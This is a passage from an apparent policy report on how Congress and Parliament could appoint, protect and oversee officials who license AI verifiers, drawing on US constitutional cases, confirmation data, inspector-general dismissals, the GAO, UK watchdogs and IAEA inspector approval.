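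Skipping the Senate did not always make appointments quick. The SEC named Kyle Hauptman on the same day as Logothetis, but he did not take his oath until August 10 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

Logothetis plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The SEC approved amendments to the underlying standard on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15. Improving a firm's system could improve every audit it does, while correcting a file improves only one. But a firm with excellent written procedures can still skip a basic check, such as visiting a client's silos. Supervisors of AI verifiers would face the same choice between reading a verifier's methods and repeating its tests, and they would probably need to do some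 of both.

The PCAOB took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The decline could reflect better audits, the board's transition or more lenient enforcement. In August 2026, the board was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. By November 23, it had approved a five-year strategy and a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12 percent less than in 2025. The budget still needed the SEC's clearance, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

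### Why Congress can't do the job itself

The House and Senate cannot choose the regulators themselves. The Supreme Court ruled on this in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), after congressional leaders had picked four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. The Court held that a commission with such members could not write binding rules or sue people who broke the law, because the Constitution lets only the president, the courts and the heads of departments appoint officers with those powers.

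The Speaker of the House therefore could not name the official who licenses AI verifiers. But *Buckley* allowed Congress's appointees to gather information, and the Court repeated the distinction in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions." Congress could hire its own engineers to test models and report to a committee, much as Cullen O'Keefe proposes for the government's own AI systems. Congress could not appoint engineers who had the power to order a company to delay a release, because they would be enforcing the law.

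If Congress instead lets the executive decide, it cannot keep a right to reverse the decision on its own. The Court struck down that arrangement, known as a legislative veto, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, to stay in the country. The House passed a resolution overturning their decision, under a law that let either chamber do so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

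Because of *Chadha*, a bill couldn't allow the Senate alone to cancel a verifier's license. It also couldn't copy the EU's delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can stop by objecting. Congress can make an agency wait, say, sixty days before a new licensing rule takes effect, but to block the rule, Congress must pass a law that the president may veto. Justice Byron White, who dissented, warned that the ruling would force Congress either to give agencies less power or to lose control over how they use it.

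The third case, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), concerned the Comptroller General, Congress's auditor. A 1985 law gave the Comptroller General the power to decide on spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, and the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. The FRONTIER Act stays within this limit because it gives the Comptroller General only the task of reporting on the market for verifiers. A bill that let the Comptroller General suspend a dangerous model would exceed the limit.

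### When an official needs a Senate vote

Under the Constitution, the president must nominate principal officers, such as the Commerce Secretary, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without a Senate vote. It can also require a Senate vote on an inferior officer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes.

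The usual test for an inferior officer comes from *Edmond v. United States* (1997), which concerned military judges who heard appeals in Coast Guard cases. Officials whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed must direct and supervise the officer's work at some level. The judges qualified as inferior officers because another official supervised them administratively and a higher court could reverse their decisions.

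In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court applied the test to patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary. They could cancel a company's patent, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court found this too much final authority for an inferior officer. It left the judges in their jobs but gave the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office the power to review their decisions.

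In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court considered a panel of medical experts that decides which preventive treatments most health insurers must cover without charge. It held that the panel's members were inferior officers, mainly because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

The Commerce Secretary's appointment of the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary without a Senate vote would probably be constitutional too, because the Secretary could dismiss that official at any time. But the answer may also depend on whether the Secretary could overturn a licensing decision. For example, the Under Secretary might revoke the license of the only verifier able to test models for biological risks. If the Secretary could restore the license, the Under Secretary would look like an inferior officer. If the law made the revocation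 final within the department, the verifier could rely on *Arthrex* to challenge it.

A sentence in the bill giving the Secretary power to review every licensing decision would remove most of this doubt, but it would also make the Under Secretary less independent. Congress therefore has to choose between an official whom the Secretary closely supervises and one who has the final say but needs Senate confirmation. The title "Under Secretary" does not affect the test.

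### Protection from dismissal

A supervisor who fears dismissal may be lenient with a company that has allies in the White House. Congress tried to protect PCAOB members from this pressure by allowing the SEC to remove them only for good cause. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that had received a critical inspection report, challenged the arrangement together with the Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group.

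When the Supreme Court decided *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the SEC could remove PCAOB board members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held by five votes to four that these two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It struck down the board members' protection but left the rest of the PCAOB intact, including the SEC's power to appoint board members, whom it classed as inferior officers. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will. It removed one chair in 2021 and pushed out the next in 2025, both times after the presidency had changed parties.

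*Trump v. Slaughter* went much further. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these grounds and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same commission.

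On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court, and the Court classed all of these as executive. Roberts answered the argument that independence keeps politics out by saying that officials whom the president can't dismiss tend to become more obedient to Congress.

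Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal, and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" for courts and agencies because the ruling left so many questions open. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. He wrote that a president can now combine the powers of many agencies, and that a business that is out of favor might escape one agency only to face another. This concern applies to AI developers because a president who controlled both the licensing of verifiers and the FTC could use both to pressure a company.

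Congress could give fixed terms to the members of an AI commission that licensed verifiers, wrote rules and fined developers, but it is fairly clear that the president could dismiss them before those terms ended. Congress also couldn't require the Senate's consent to a dismissal. The Court rejected that requirement in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a fired postmaster, and *Slaughter* reaffirmed that ruling.

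On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*. The justices relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which goes back to the first national banks. A new AI regulator would have no such history to support the same protection.

The law is less certain for officials whom a department head appoints. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of such inferior officers, and that *Slaughter* did not explicitly decide whether Congress still may. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and could reach federal employees well below the top. Even before *Slaughter*, the Court had come to accept protection from dismissal only for inferior officers with limited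 duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. An Under Secretary who writes licensing rules would have trouble meeting that description, though a government engineer who only runs tests would have a better chance.

Congress has other ways to slow a president who wants to control an AI commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum before an agency can act, or a supermajority for important decisions. For example, a five-member commission might need four votes to revoke a verifier's license, so that the president's party could not do it alone.

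These rules can backfire, because a president who wanted no audits could fire enough members to leave the commission without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in 2025 after Trump fired member Gwynne Wilcox. A quorum rule therefore protects companies from hasty decisions better than it protects the public from inaction. Congress could reduce the damage by letting annual audits and access to records continue automatically when the commission lacks a quorum.

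### Private verifiers and public power

Licensed AI verifiers would not be government officers, so the appointment rules would not ordinarily apply to them. Their private status instead raises the question of how much public power Congress can give to people outside the government.

Calling a body private does not settle whether it is part of the government for constitutional purposes. The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation, and Sarbanes-Oxley declares that it is not a government agency, but both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund* accepted that it was part of the government for those purposes. Congress created the PCAOB, and the SEC appoints its members. By contrast, a licensed verifier (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act would have private founders who chose its directors, and a license would not make it a public body.

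The leading case against private regulatory power is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let large coal producers and miners agree on working hours and wages that bound the rest of the industry. The Court objected that some companies were regulating others whose interests might conflict with their own. Congress then changed the system so that private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

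*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) follows the same pattern. A private company estimates how much telephone companies should pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. Private bodies may advise and calculate as long as a public agency controls the outcome.

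An IVO that only tested models and wrote reports would probably stay within this limit. It could not punish a developer or stop a release, and government officials would supervise it and enforce its right of access. A developer might object that a bad report could ruin its business, but a financial auditor's report can do the same, and the law has required listed companies to have auditors for decades.

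The risk would grow if an IVO's recommendations became binding automatically. If an IVO told a developer to retrain a model at a cost of $300 million, and the regulations required the developer to comply within 14 days, the IVO would be exercising something close to government power. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view of FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers, finding that it probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The FRONTIER Act's regulations on compulsory corrections would be legally safer if a government official had to confirm each correction, although each added review would keep a dangerous model in use for longer.

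*Carter Coal* also gives Congress a reason to write strict conflict-of-interest rules. If an IVO earned most of its income from one developer and assessed that developer's main rival, the rival could argue that a competitor's business partner was regulating it.

The table below applies these rules to the choices Congress would face in designing a system of AI audits.

| Choice for Congress | Status | Reason |
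|---|---|---|
| Require a Senate vote on the official who licenses verifiers | Allowed | The Constitution permits it for both principal and inferior officers |
| Let the Commerce Secretary appoint that official alone | Allowed if the Secretary supervises the official and can reverse decisions | *Edmond*, *Arthrex*, *Braidwood* |
| Employ its own experts to study models and report to committees | Allowed | *Buckley* and *Slaughter* |
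| Set quorums or supermajorities for a licensing commission | Probably allowed | The Court has never questioned general procedural rules, according to the Congressional Research Service |
| Use licensed private verifiers who test and report | Probably allowed | A public agency keeps control, as in *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* |
| Appoint the licensing official itself | Not allowed | *Buckley* |
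| Cancel a license or an emergency order by a vote of one or both chambers, without a law | Not allowed | *Chadha* |
| Give enforcement powers to an officer whom Congress can remove | Not allowed | *Bowsher* |
| Require the Senate's consent before the president dismisses a commissioner | Not allowed | *Myers* |
| Protect the members of a commission with enforcement powers from dismissal | Almost certainly not allowed | *Slaughter* |
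| Protect an inferior officer whom the Secretary appoints | Contested, and harder if the officer makes policy | *Slaughter* left the question open |
| Make a private verifier's corrections binding without government review | Contested, with a high risk of failure in court | *Carter Coal* and the FINRA case |

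## Watchdogs appointed with a legislature's consent in the US and the UK

Congress may require a Senate vote on the official who licenses AI verifiers, but it almost certainly can't stop the president from dismissing a commission that licenses them. The Senate already votes on more than 1,300 officials, including the inspectors general who investigate government departments, and a vote typically adds about six months to an appointment. In the UK, Parliament's role ranges from a binding vote to a hearing that ministers can ignore. In both countries, a watchdog's independence depends less on the vote than on who can dismiss the watchdog.

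### How long the Senate takes

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, publishes average confirmation times. Its clock starts when the president formally sends a nomination to the Senate and stops when the Senate confirms the nominee. The figures cover all civilian posts except judges, US attorneys and US marshals, as Partnership for Public Service's *Senate Confirmations Slow to a Crawl* (2024) explains. The Fulcrum's *Does it take six months on average for the Senate to confirm* lists the averages for seven presidents:

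| President | Average days from nomination to confirmation |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 69.4 |
| George H. W. Bush | 64.7 |
| Bill Clinton | 100.3 |
| George W. Bush | 108.2 |
| Barack Obama | 153.3 |
| Donald Trump (first term) | 160.5 |
| Joe Biden (to November 11, 2024) | 192 |

The post usually stands empty for longer than this, because the count starts only at the nomination. Choosing a candidate, checking their background with the FBI and reviewing possible conflicts of interest can take months, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Senate Confirmations Issue Brief* (2020). The averages also leave out nominees who were not confirmed. The Partnership for Public Service's *Understanding Committee and Floor Delays During The Senate Confirmation Process* (2024) found that 78 of 736 Biden nominations went unconfirmed.

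In Trump's second term, the average confirmation time had reached 157 days by day 400, compared with 78 days in his first term, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*. The 78 days must cover the same early period, since the average for his whole first term was 160.5 days. Because a president's average tends to rise over time, the 157 days don't show that the Senate has become faster than it was under Biden, whose average was 172.3 days after three years (Partnership for Public Service, 2024) and about 192 near the end of his term.

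An Under Secretary for AI would probably have to go through the Senate Commerce Committee, which was the slowest major committee under Biden. Nominees spent an average of 151 days there, compared with 58 in the Veterans' Affairs Committee. Across all committees, Biden's nominees then waited another 70 days for a vote of the full Senate, which suggests a total wait of 221 days for an Under Secretary for AI.

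Since September 2025, the US Senate has been able to confirm nominees in groups by a simple majority. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* (2025) calculates that confirming 108 people one at a time would have taken 378 hours of floor time, versus 62.5 hours as a group. By May 2026, the Senate had confirmed 301 nominees this way, more than 60 percent of the civilian confirmations in Trump's second term, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Republicans Will Once Again Overcome Democrats' Nominations Blockade* (2026).

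The rule shortens only the last stage, since committees still examine each nominee, but it also weakens the final vote. Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026) describes a group of 74 nominees. A senator who objected to one of them would have had to vote against the other 73 or persuade the leadership to remove the name beforehand. If the head of an AI inspectorate were on such a list, the Senate's consent would be weak evidence of that person's fitness for the job.

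The Senate can confirm nominees quickly for posts it considers urgent. Since 1981, it has confirmed Cabinet secretaries in an average of 25 days, compared with 112 for other nominees.

### Acting officials

When a Senate-confirmed official leaves, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 usually allows someone else to do the job temporarily. The official's deputy, or "first assistant," takes over by default, but the president can instead choose another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the agency.

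According to GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, if the president nominates nobody, an acting official can serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, or up to 300 if the vacancy falls around a new president's inauguration. If the president nominates someone, the acting official can stay until the Senate deals with the nomination. If the Senate rejects or returns it, the acting official gets another 210 days. The same applies to a second nomination but not to a third.

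Suppose the head of an agency's audit bureau resigned on January 10 of an ordinary year. Her deputy could run the bureau until early August. If the president sent the Senate a nominee in July, the deputy could stay until the Senate voted, even if that took another year.

Once the time runs out, only the head of the agency may perform the duties that the law assigns specifically to the vacant post. If anyone else performs them, their decisions have no legal force. Agencies sometimes get around this restriction by delegating the duties, and courts have sometimes allowed it, according to Brannon and Wilhelm's *The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* (2025).

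The Partnership argues that relying heavily on acting officials weakens congressional oversight and long-term planning, because acting officials often lack the authority of confirmed ones and don't know how long they will stay. O'Connell's *Actings* (2020) questions the usual criticism of them as "substitute teachers" or "workarounds." Her doubts seem reasonable for routine work, since a deputy may know the agency better than any nominee.

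Acting appointments are a particular problem for watchdogs because a president can replace an acting official without waiting for anyone's approval. In 2020, fellow inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, to lead a committee overseeing pandemic spending. About a week later, President Trump replaced him as acting inspector general, which disqualified him from leading the committee.

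### What a Senate vote would do to the FRONTIER Act timetable

The table below shows how the FRONTIER Act's timetable would change if its Under Secretary needed a Senate vote. It keeps the earlier assumptions that the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027, and that the first license comes a year after the licensing office can start work. It also assumes that the president nominates someone on the day of enactment and that the Senate takes 192 days, the average under Biden.

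| Step | No Senate vote | Senate vote, with an interim official | Senate vote, with nobody in charge meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary takes office | March 1, 2027 | September 9, 2027 | September 9, 2027 |
| First verifier gets a license | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 | September 9, 2028 |
| Existing very large developers must have hired a verifier | March 1, 2029 | March 1, 2029 | September 9, 2029 |
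| First report on a developer that waited until the deadline | About September 1, 2029 | About September 1, 2029 | About March 9, 2030 |

An interim official with full powers could remove the delay. Without one, the new Under Secretary would take office 12 days after the deadline for writing the licensing rules, and licensing would start up to 192 days late. The delay would be about ten months assuming the Commerce Committee's slower average and three months to find and vet a nominee.

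Staff could shorten the delay by drafting the rules while the nominee awaited Senate confirmation. But *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorizes no money for the office and no special power to hire technical experts. The June draft would have given much of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorized $100 million a year for it. According to the post, a new office would be unlikely to finish the rules in 180 days even without a Senate vote.

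Congress also couldn't assume that the Vacancies Act would supply an interim official, because the act applies when an officer dies, resigns or otherwise can't do the job, and nobody would have held this post before. The Commerce Secretary might claim the power to do the Under Secretary's work personally, which would save time but defeat the purpose of the vote.

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, it let the Treasury Secretary run the agency until the Senate confirmed a director, but government lawyers and auditors concluded that the Secretary couldn't use the bureau's new powers over nonbank lenders. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. President Obama nominated Richard Cordray that July and installed him during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012. The Senate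 did not confirm him until July 2013.

Opponents of AI licensing could use the same tactic, refusing to confirm anyone unless Congress weakened the verifiers' access to company records. A sentence in the FRONTIER Act could prevent this by giving an existing official all of the Under Secretary's powers until the Senate confirmed the first Under Secretary. But a president who liked the interim official would then have little reason to nominate anyone.

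### Inspectors general

An inspector general looks for fraud, waste and abuse inside a government agency. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president nominates the inspectors general of Cabinet departments and some other large agencies, and the Senate confirms them. The president must choose them for their integrity and ability, regardless of party. The heads of many smaller agencies appoint their own. Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from outside it. An AI inspector with the same powers could demand a developer's safety tests without first negotiating access.

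Presidents and the Senate have often left these posts without a confirmed holder for years. The State Department had no confirmed inspector general for more than five years, until 2013, and acting leaders ran the Interior Department's inspector general office for about a decade, until 2019. The Defense Department had no confirmed inspector general for almost seven years, until the Senate confirmed Robert Storch in November 2022. The Senate caused only part of these delays, because presidents went long periods without nominating anyone.

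Brannon and Wilhelm note that the Vacancies Act's main penalty doesn't apply to inspectors general, so an acting inspector general who stays past the Act's time limit can still make valid decisions. This keeps audits going but makes it easier for a president to leave the post vacant.

Storch served for about two years. On January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House dismissed him and at least 16 other inspectors general, including all but two of those in Cabinet agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports these Cabinet figures and says the dismissed officials received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities." The agencies then cut off the officials' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

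The law allowed the president to dismiss inspectors general but required him to give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022, Congress also began requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons," Law&Crime reports. It did so because Trump had dismissed inspectors general in his first term by saying only that he had lost confidence in them. When he dismissed more in January 2025, he gave neither the notice nor the reasons.

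Storch and seven others sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington wrote that Trump had violated the act and that this was "obvious," as Spector reported for Reuters. She still refused to reinstate the inspectors general, who had to show irreparable harm to get such an order. She reasoned that they had lost the chance to work for another 30 days, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that this was "not irreparable harm." If she had reinstated them, the president could have put them on leave, sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

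Reyes did not decide whether the Constitution lets Congress impose these conditions on the president. She put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which would settle the case without a trial. The plaintiffs are also seeking back pay. They might win it, but it would not reopen the investigations that the dismissals interrupted.

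The Senate had confirmed all eight plaintiffs, but its vote gave them no protection. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, who was not a plaintiff, told Government Executive (2025) that he hoped the ruling would lead to better safeguards. A notice period can help if a president observes it, because it gives Congress a month to ask what the inspector was investigating. It helps much less if a president who ignores it faces only a lawsuit over a month's work.

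The vote also does little to keep out partisan successors when the president's party controls the Senate. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general, and his nomination advanced in June 2025. A department's employees may hesitate to report wrongdoing by the president's appointees to a former politician from the president's party, even one who would investigate fairly.

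### The Comptroller General

The Comptroller General runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and, under the FRONTIER Act, would report on the market for AI verifiers. Congress tried to make the Comptroller General's appointment less partisan by adding a step before the president's nomination.

When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) needs a new head, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people to the president. The president nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nominee. The commission consists of the party leaders in both chambers, the Senate's president pro tempore, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees that oversee the GAO. *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* (Morley, 2025) lists six Republicans and four Democrats on the commission for the latest search.

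The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term. Congress can end it early only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific reasons. David Walker, who held the office from 1998 to 2008, told Marshall-Genzer (2026), in *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office*, that Congress has never done so. The president can't dismiss the Comptroller General, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* the office can't hold executive powers.

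The procedure has been slow but has produced agreement. Gene Dodaro became acting Comptroller General when Walker left in March 2008, and the Senate did not confirm him until December 2010, though it did so without objection. The commission's search took about a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*.

Dodaro's term ended on December 29, 2025. A departing Comptroller General designates an acting successor, and Orice Williams Brown took over on December 30, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) reports that she had worked at GAO for more than three decades and was its chief operating officer.

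Brown was still in charge more than 11 months later. The Vacancies Act doesn't apply to the GAO, as CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard* notes, so its 210-day limit doesn't affect her and the president can't use it to replace her. Under her leadership, the GAO reported in November 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse that turned out to be useless as a detention center. The Senate hadn't confirmed either Brown or Fine for their acting roles. Fine lost his as soon as the president chose someone else, but Brown could publish unwelcome findings without that risk.

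On November 16, 2026, after Republicans had lost their Senate majority in the elections but before the new Congress met, the White House nominated Eric Ueland to the GAO. He is a deputy director of the president's budget office, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. The GAO has found that this office broke the law on withholding federal funds 12 times, and the budget office's director, Russell Vought, has said that the GAO shouldn't exist.

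Senator Gary Peters, a member of the selection commission, said it had never met to discuss candidates. Walker and Dodaro say that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee handling the nomination, asked for names to be sent to him instead. Walker called the process "illegal." WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that James Lankford, a Republican on the committee, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but wasn't sure it had followed the spirit.

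Both views are understandable. The statute requires the commission to recommend candidates but doesn't expressly require the president to choose one of them. According to CREW, every earlier president who made a nomination under this procedure chose a recommended candidate, which may be why Congress never saw a need to put the requirement in the statute.

The committee held its hearing three days after the nomination. Ueland shared the one-hour hearing with 12 other nominees, which left less than five minutes for each. He told senators that he wouldn't be a "stooge" or a "lackey." IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had deliberately not read the GAO's findings against the budget office, because he didn't want to prejudge them. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line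 vote* reports that the committee approved him eight to seven on December 1, with every Democrat opposed.

This took 15 days, compared with the average of 121 that Biden's nominees spent in committee. The Senate can evidently vote quickly when the majority wants to, but in this case speed meant giving up the search and interviews that had made earlier nominees acceptable to both parties. In a letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees the GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss."

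In early December, Ueland was waiting for a full Senate vote. Thom Tillis, a Republican, opposed including him in a group of nominees, which made a quick confirmation harder. If the Senate doesn't vote before the new Congress begins in January, the nomination will lapse, and any new nominee will face a Democratic majority.

If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could serve until late 2041, and a future president could not remove him. The 15-year term, meant to protect an impartial auditor, would also protect a partisan one. Congress should therefore be careful about giving the head of an AI inspectorate a long, secure term unless it also makes the selection process hard to bypass. For the Comptroller General, it could bar the Senate from voting on anyone not on the commission's list, although a future majority could waive such a rule.

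### Three strengths of parliamentary consent in the UK

The British counterpart of the Comptroller General is the Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office and checks how the government spends its money. The prime minister proposes a candidate in a motion to the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament. If MPs approve the motion, the king makes the formal appointment. The term is ten years and can't be renewed. The auditor can be removed only at the request of both the Commons and the House of Lords.

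The prime minister can propose the motion to appoint the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is always an opposition MP. This gives the opposition a say even though the government normally has a Commons majority and could win the vote alone. The US selection commission was meant to secure similar cross-party support, but the White House bypassed it, which a British prime minister could not do without changing the law. The UK procedure can also avoid a gap between appointments. Gareth Davies took over in June 2019, immediately after his predecessor's term ended.

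The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts that the UK government must use for its budget. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, chooses the OBR's chair but needs the consent of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs from several parties, to appoint or dismiss them. George Osborne proposed both vetoes in 2010, and Parliament made them law in 2011.

The committee's veto over dismissal protects the OBR from a chancellor who dislikes its forecasts, but it can't protect a chair from pressure to resign, because a resignation doesn't need the committee's consent. In November 2025, the OBR accidentally made its budget forecast available online before the chancellor's speech, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. He took responsibility for a real mistake, so his departure is poor evidence of political interference.

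For many other public posts, a committee of MPs questions the minister's preferred candidate at a pre-appointment hearing and publishes its opinion, which the minister can ignore. Committees have held well over a hundred of these hearings since they began in 2008. They declined to endorse the candidate in at least six cases, and the minister went ahead anyway in at least five: the children's commissioner in 2009, the head of the Office for Fair Access in 2012, the chief inspector of schools in 2016, and the chairs of the Charity Commission in 2018 and 2022. In the sixth case, a candidate for chief inspector of probation withdrew in 2011.

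These numbers probably understate the committees' influence. In 2011, Janet Finch withdrew as the candidate to chair the UK Statistics Authority after a hearing, although the committee had not published a report against her. Ministers may also avoid candidates who would embarrass them. But an advisory hearing can't stop a determined minister. In 2018, the Conservative government appointed Tina Stowell, a former Conservative leader of the House of Lords, to chair the Charity Commission, although MPs of all parties on the culture committee opposed her, partly because they doubted her political neutrality.

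The refusal to endorse Stowell also suggests that a binding committee vote could work even when the governing party has a majority on the committee, because Conservative MPs opposed their own government's candidate. Under the OBR's rules, the minister would have had to find someone else.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute does much of the work that a statutory AI inspectorate would do, but Parliament has no formal role in choosing its leaders. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament defines its powers or guarantees its existence.

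The table compares it with the three kinds of parliamentary consent.

| Post | Parliament's role in the appointment | Who can dismiss | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller and Auditor General | Commons vote, with the agreement of an opposition MP | The king, at the request of both Houses | Legal right to government documents |
| Chair of the OBR | Treasury Committee must consent | The chancellor, if the committee consents | Legal right to government information needed for forecasts |
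| Posts with a pre-appointment hearing | Committee gives an opinion | Usually the minister | Depends on the post |
| Director of the AI Security Institute | None | The department, under civil service rules | Voluntary agreements with developers |

The department appoints the institute's director as a civil servant. The first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had led the preceding government taskforce since the prime minister and the technology secretary selected him in June 2023. Ministers could therefore have a team testing models within months, and they can change its work just as quickly. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did not need a vote in Parliament to rename the institute and announce that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

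The institute needs developers' permission to test their models. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had not given the institute that access. Cooperation then improved, and the institute and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. But a company can still end the arrangement if it dislikes the results, and the institute can't ask a court to make the company continue.

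The informal setup has helped the institute recruit researchers and start work sooner than a regulator that had to wait for a law. Its weakness is that no statute guarantees the institute's right to publish, and the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In 2025, the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A minister negotiating over a new data center might prefer the institute to delay a damaging report.

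In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill could give the regulator or the institute a legal right to test models, which would matter more than any vote on who runs it. The OBR's appointment rules would probably suit an AI regulator best. Under them, the Treasury Committee must consent to both appointments and dismissals, and it can question a candidate without waiting for time on the floor of the Commons. A law that copied only the pre-appointment hearing would leave both decisions to a minister.

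## Nuclear inspectors: parliamentary approval in the United States and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that governments aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Legislatures have a large say in whether these inspectors may enter a country but almost none in who they are. The United States took more than ten years to bring a new set of inspection rights into force, and the proposals were before Congress for nearly half of that time. Iran's parliament took access away much faster. In June 2025, it voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA one day after a ceasefire with Israel, and the law took effect a week later.

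### Approving inspections and approving inspectors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs. Each country signs its own agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), usually based on a model text, INFCIRC/153. The agreement takes effect when the government tells the IAEA that it has met its legal and constitutional requirements, which in many countries include a vote in parliament.

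The state then accepts or rejects each inspector individually, in a step called designation. According to an early IAEA document, designation means assigning inspectors to a task, not hiring them. The IAEA recruits and pays its inspectors, and the state decides only whether a particular person may work on its territory.

Under paragraph 85 of the IAEA model agreement, the agency's director general sends the state a proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The IAEA can designate only people the state has accepted, so a government can keep an inspector out by not replying. The state can also object later, at any time and without giving reasons, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. A set of slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describes this arrangement under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected."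 If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the 35-country Board of Governors.

OpenAI can likewise turn away any member of Transluce's team, whereas in the EU a developer has to prove its objection to an expert.

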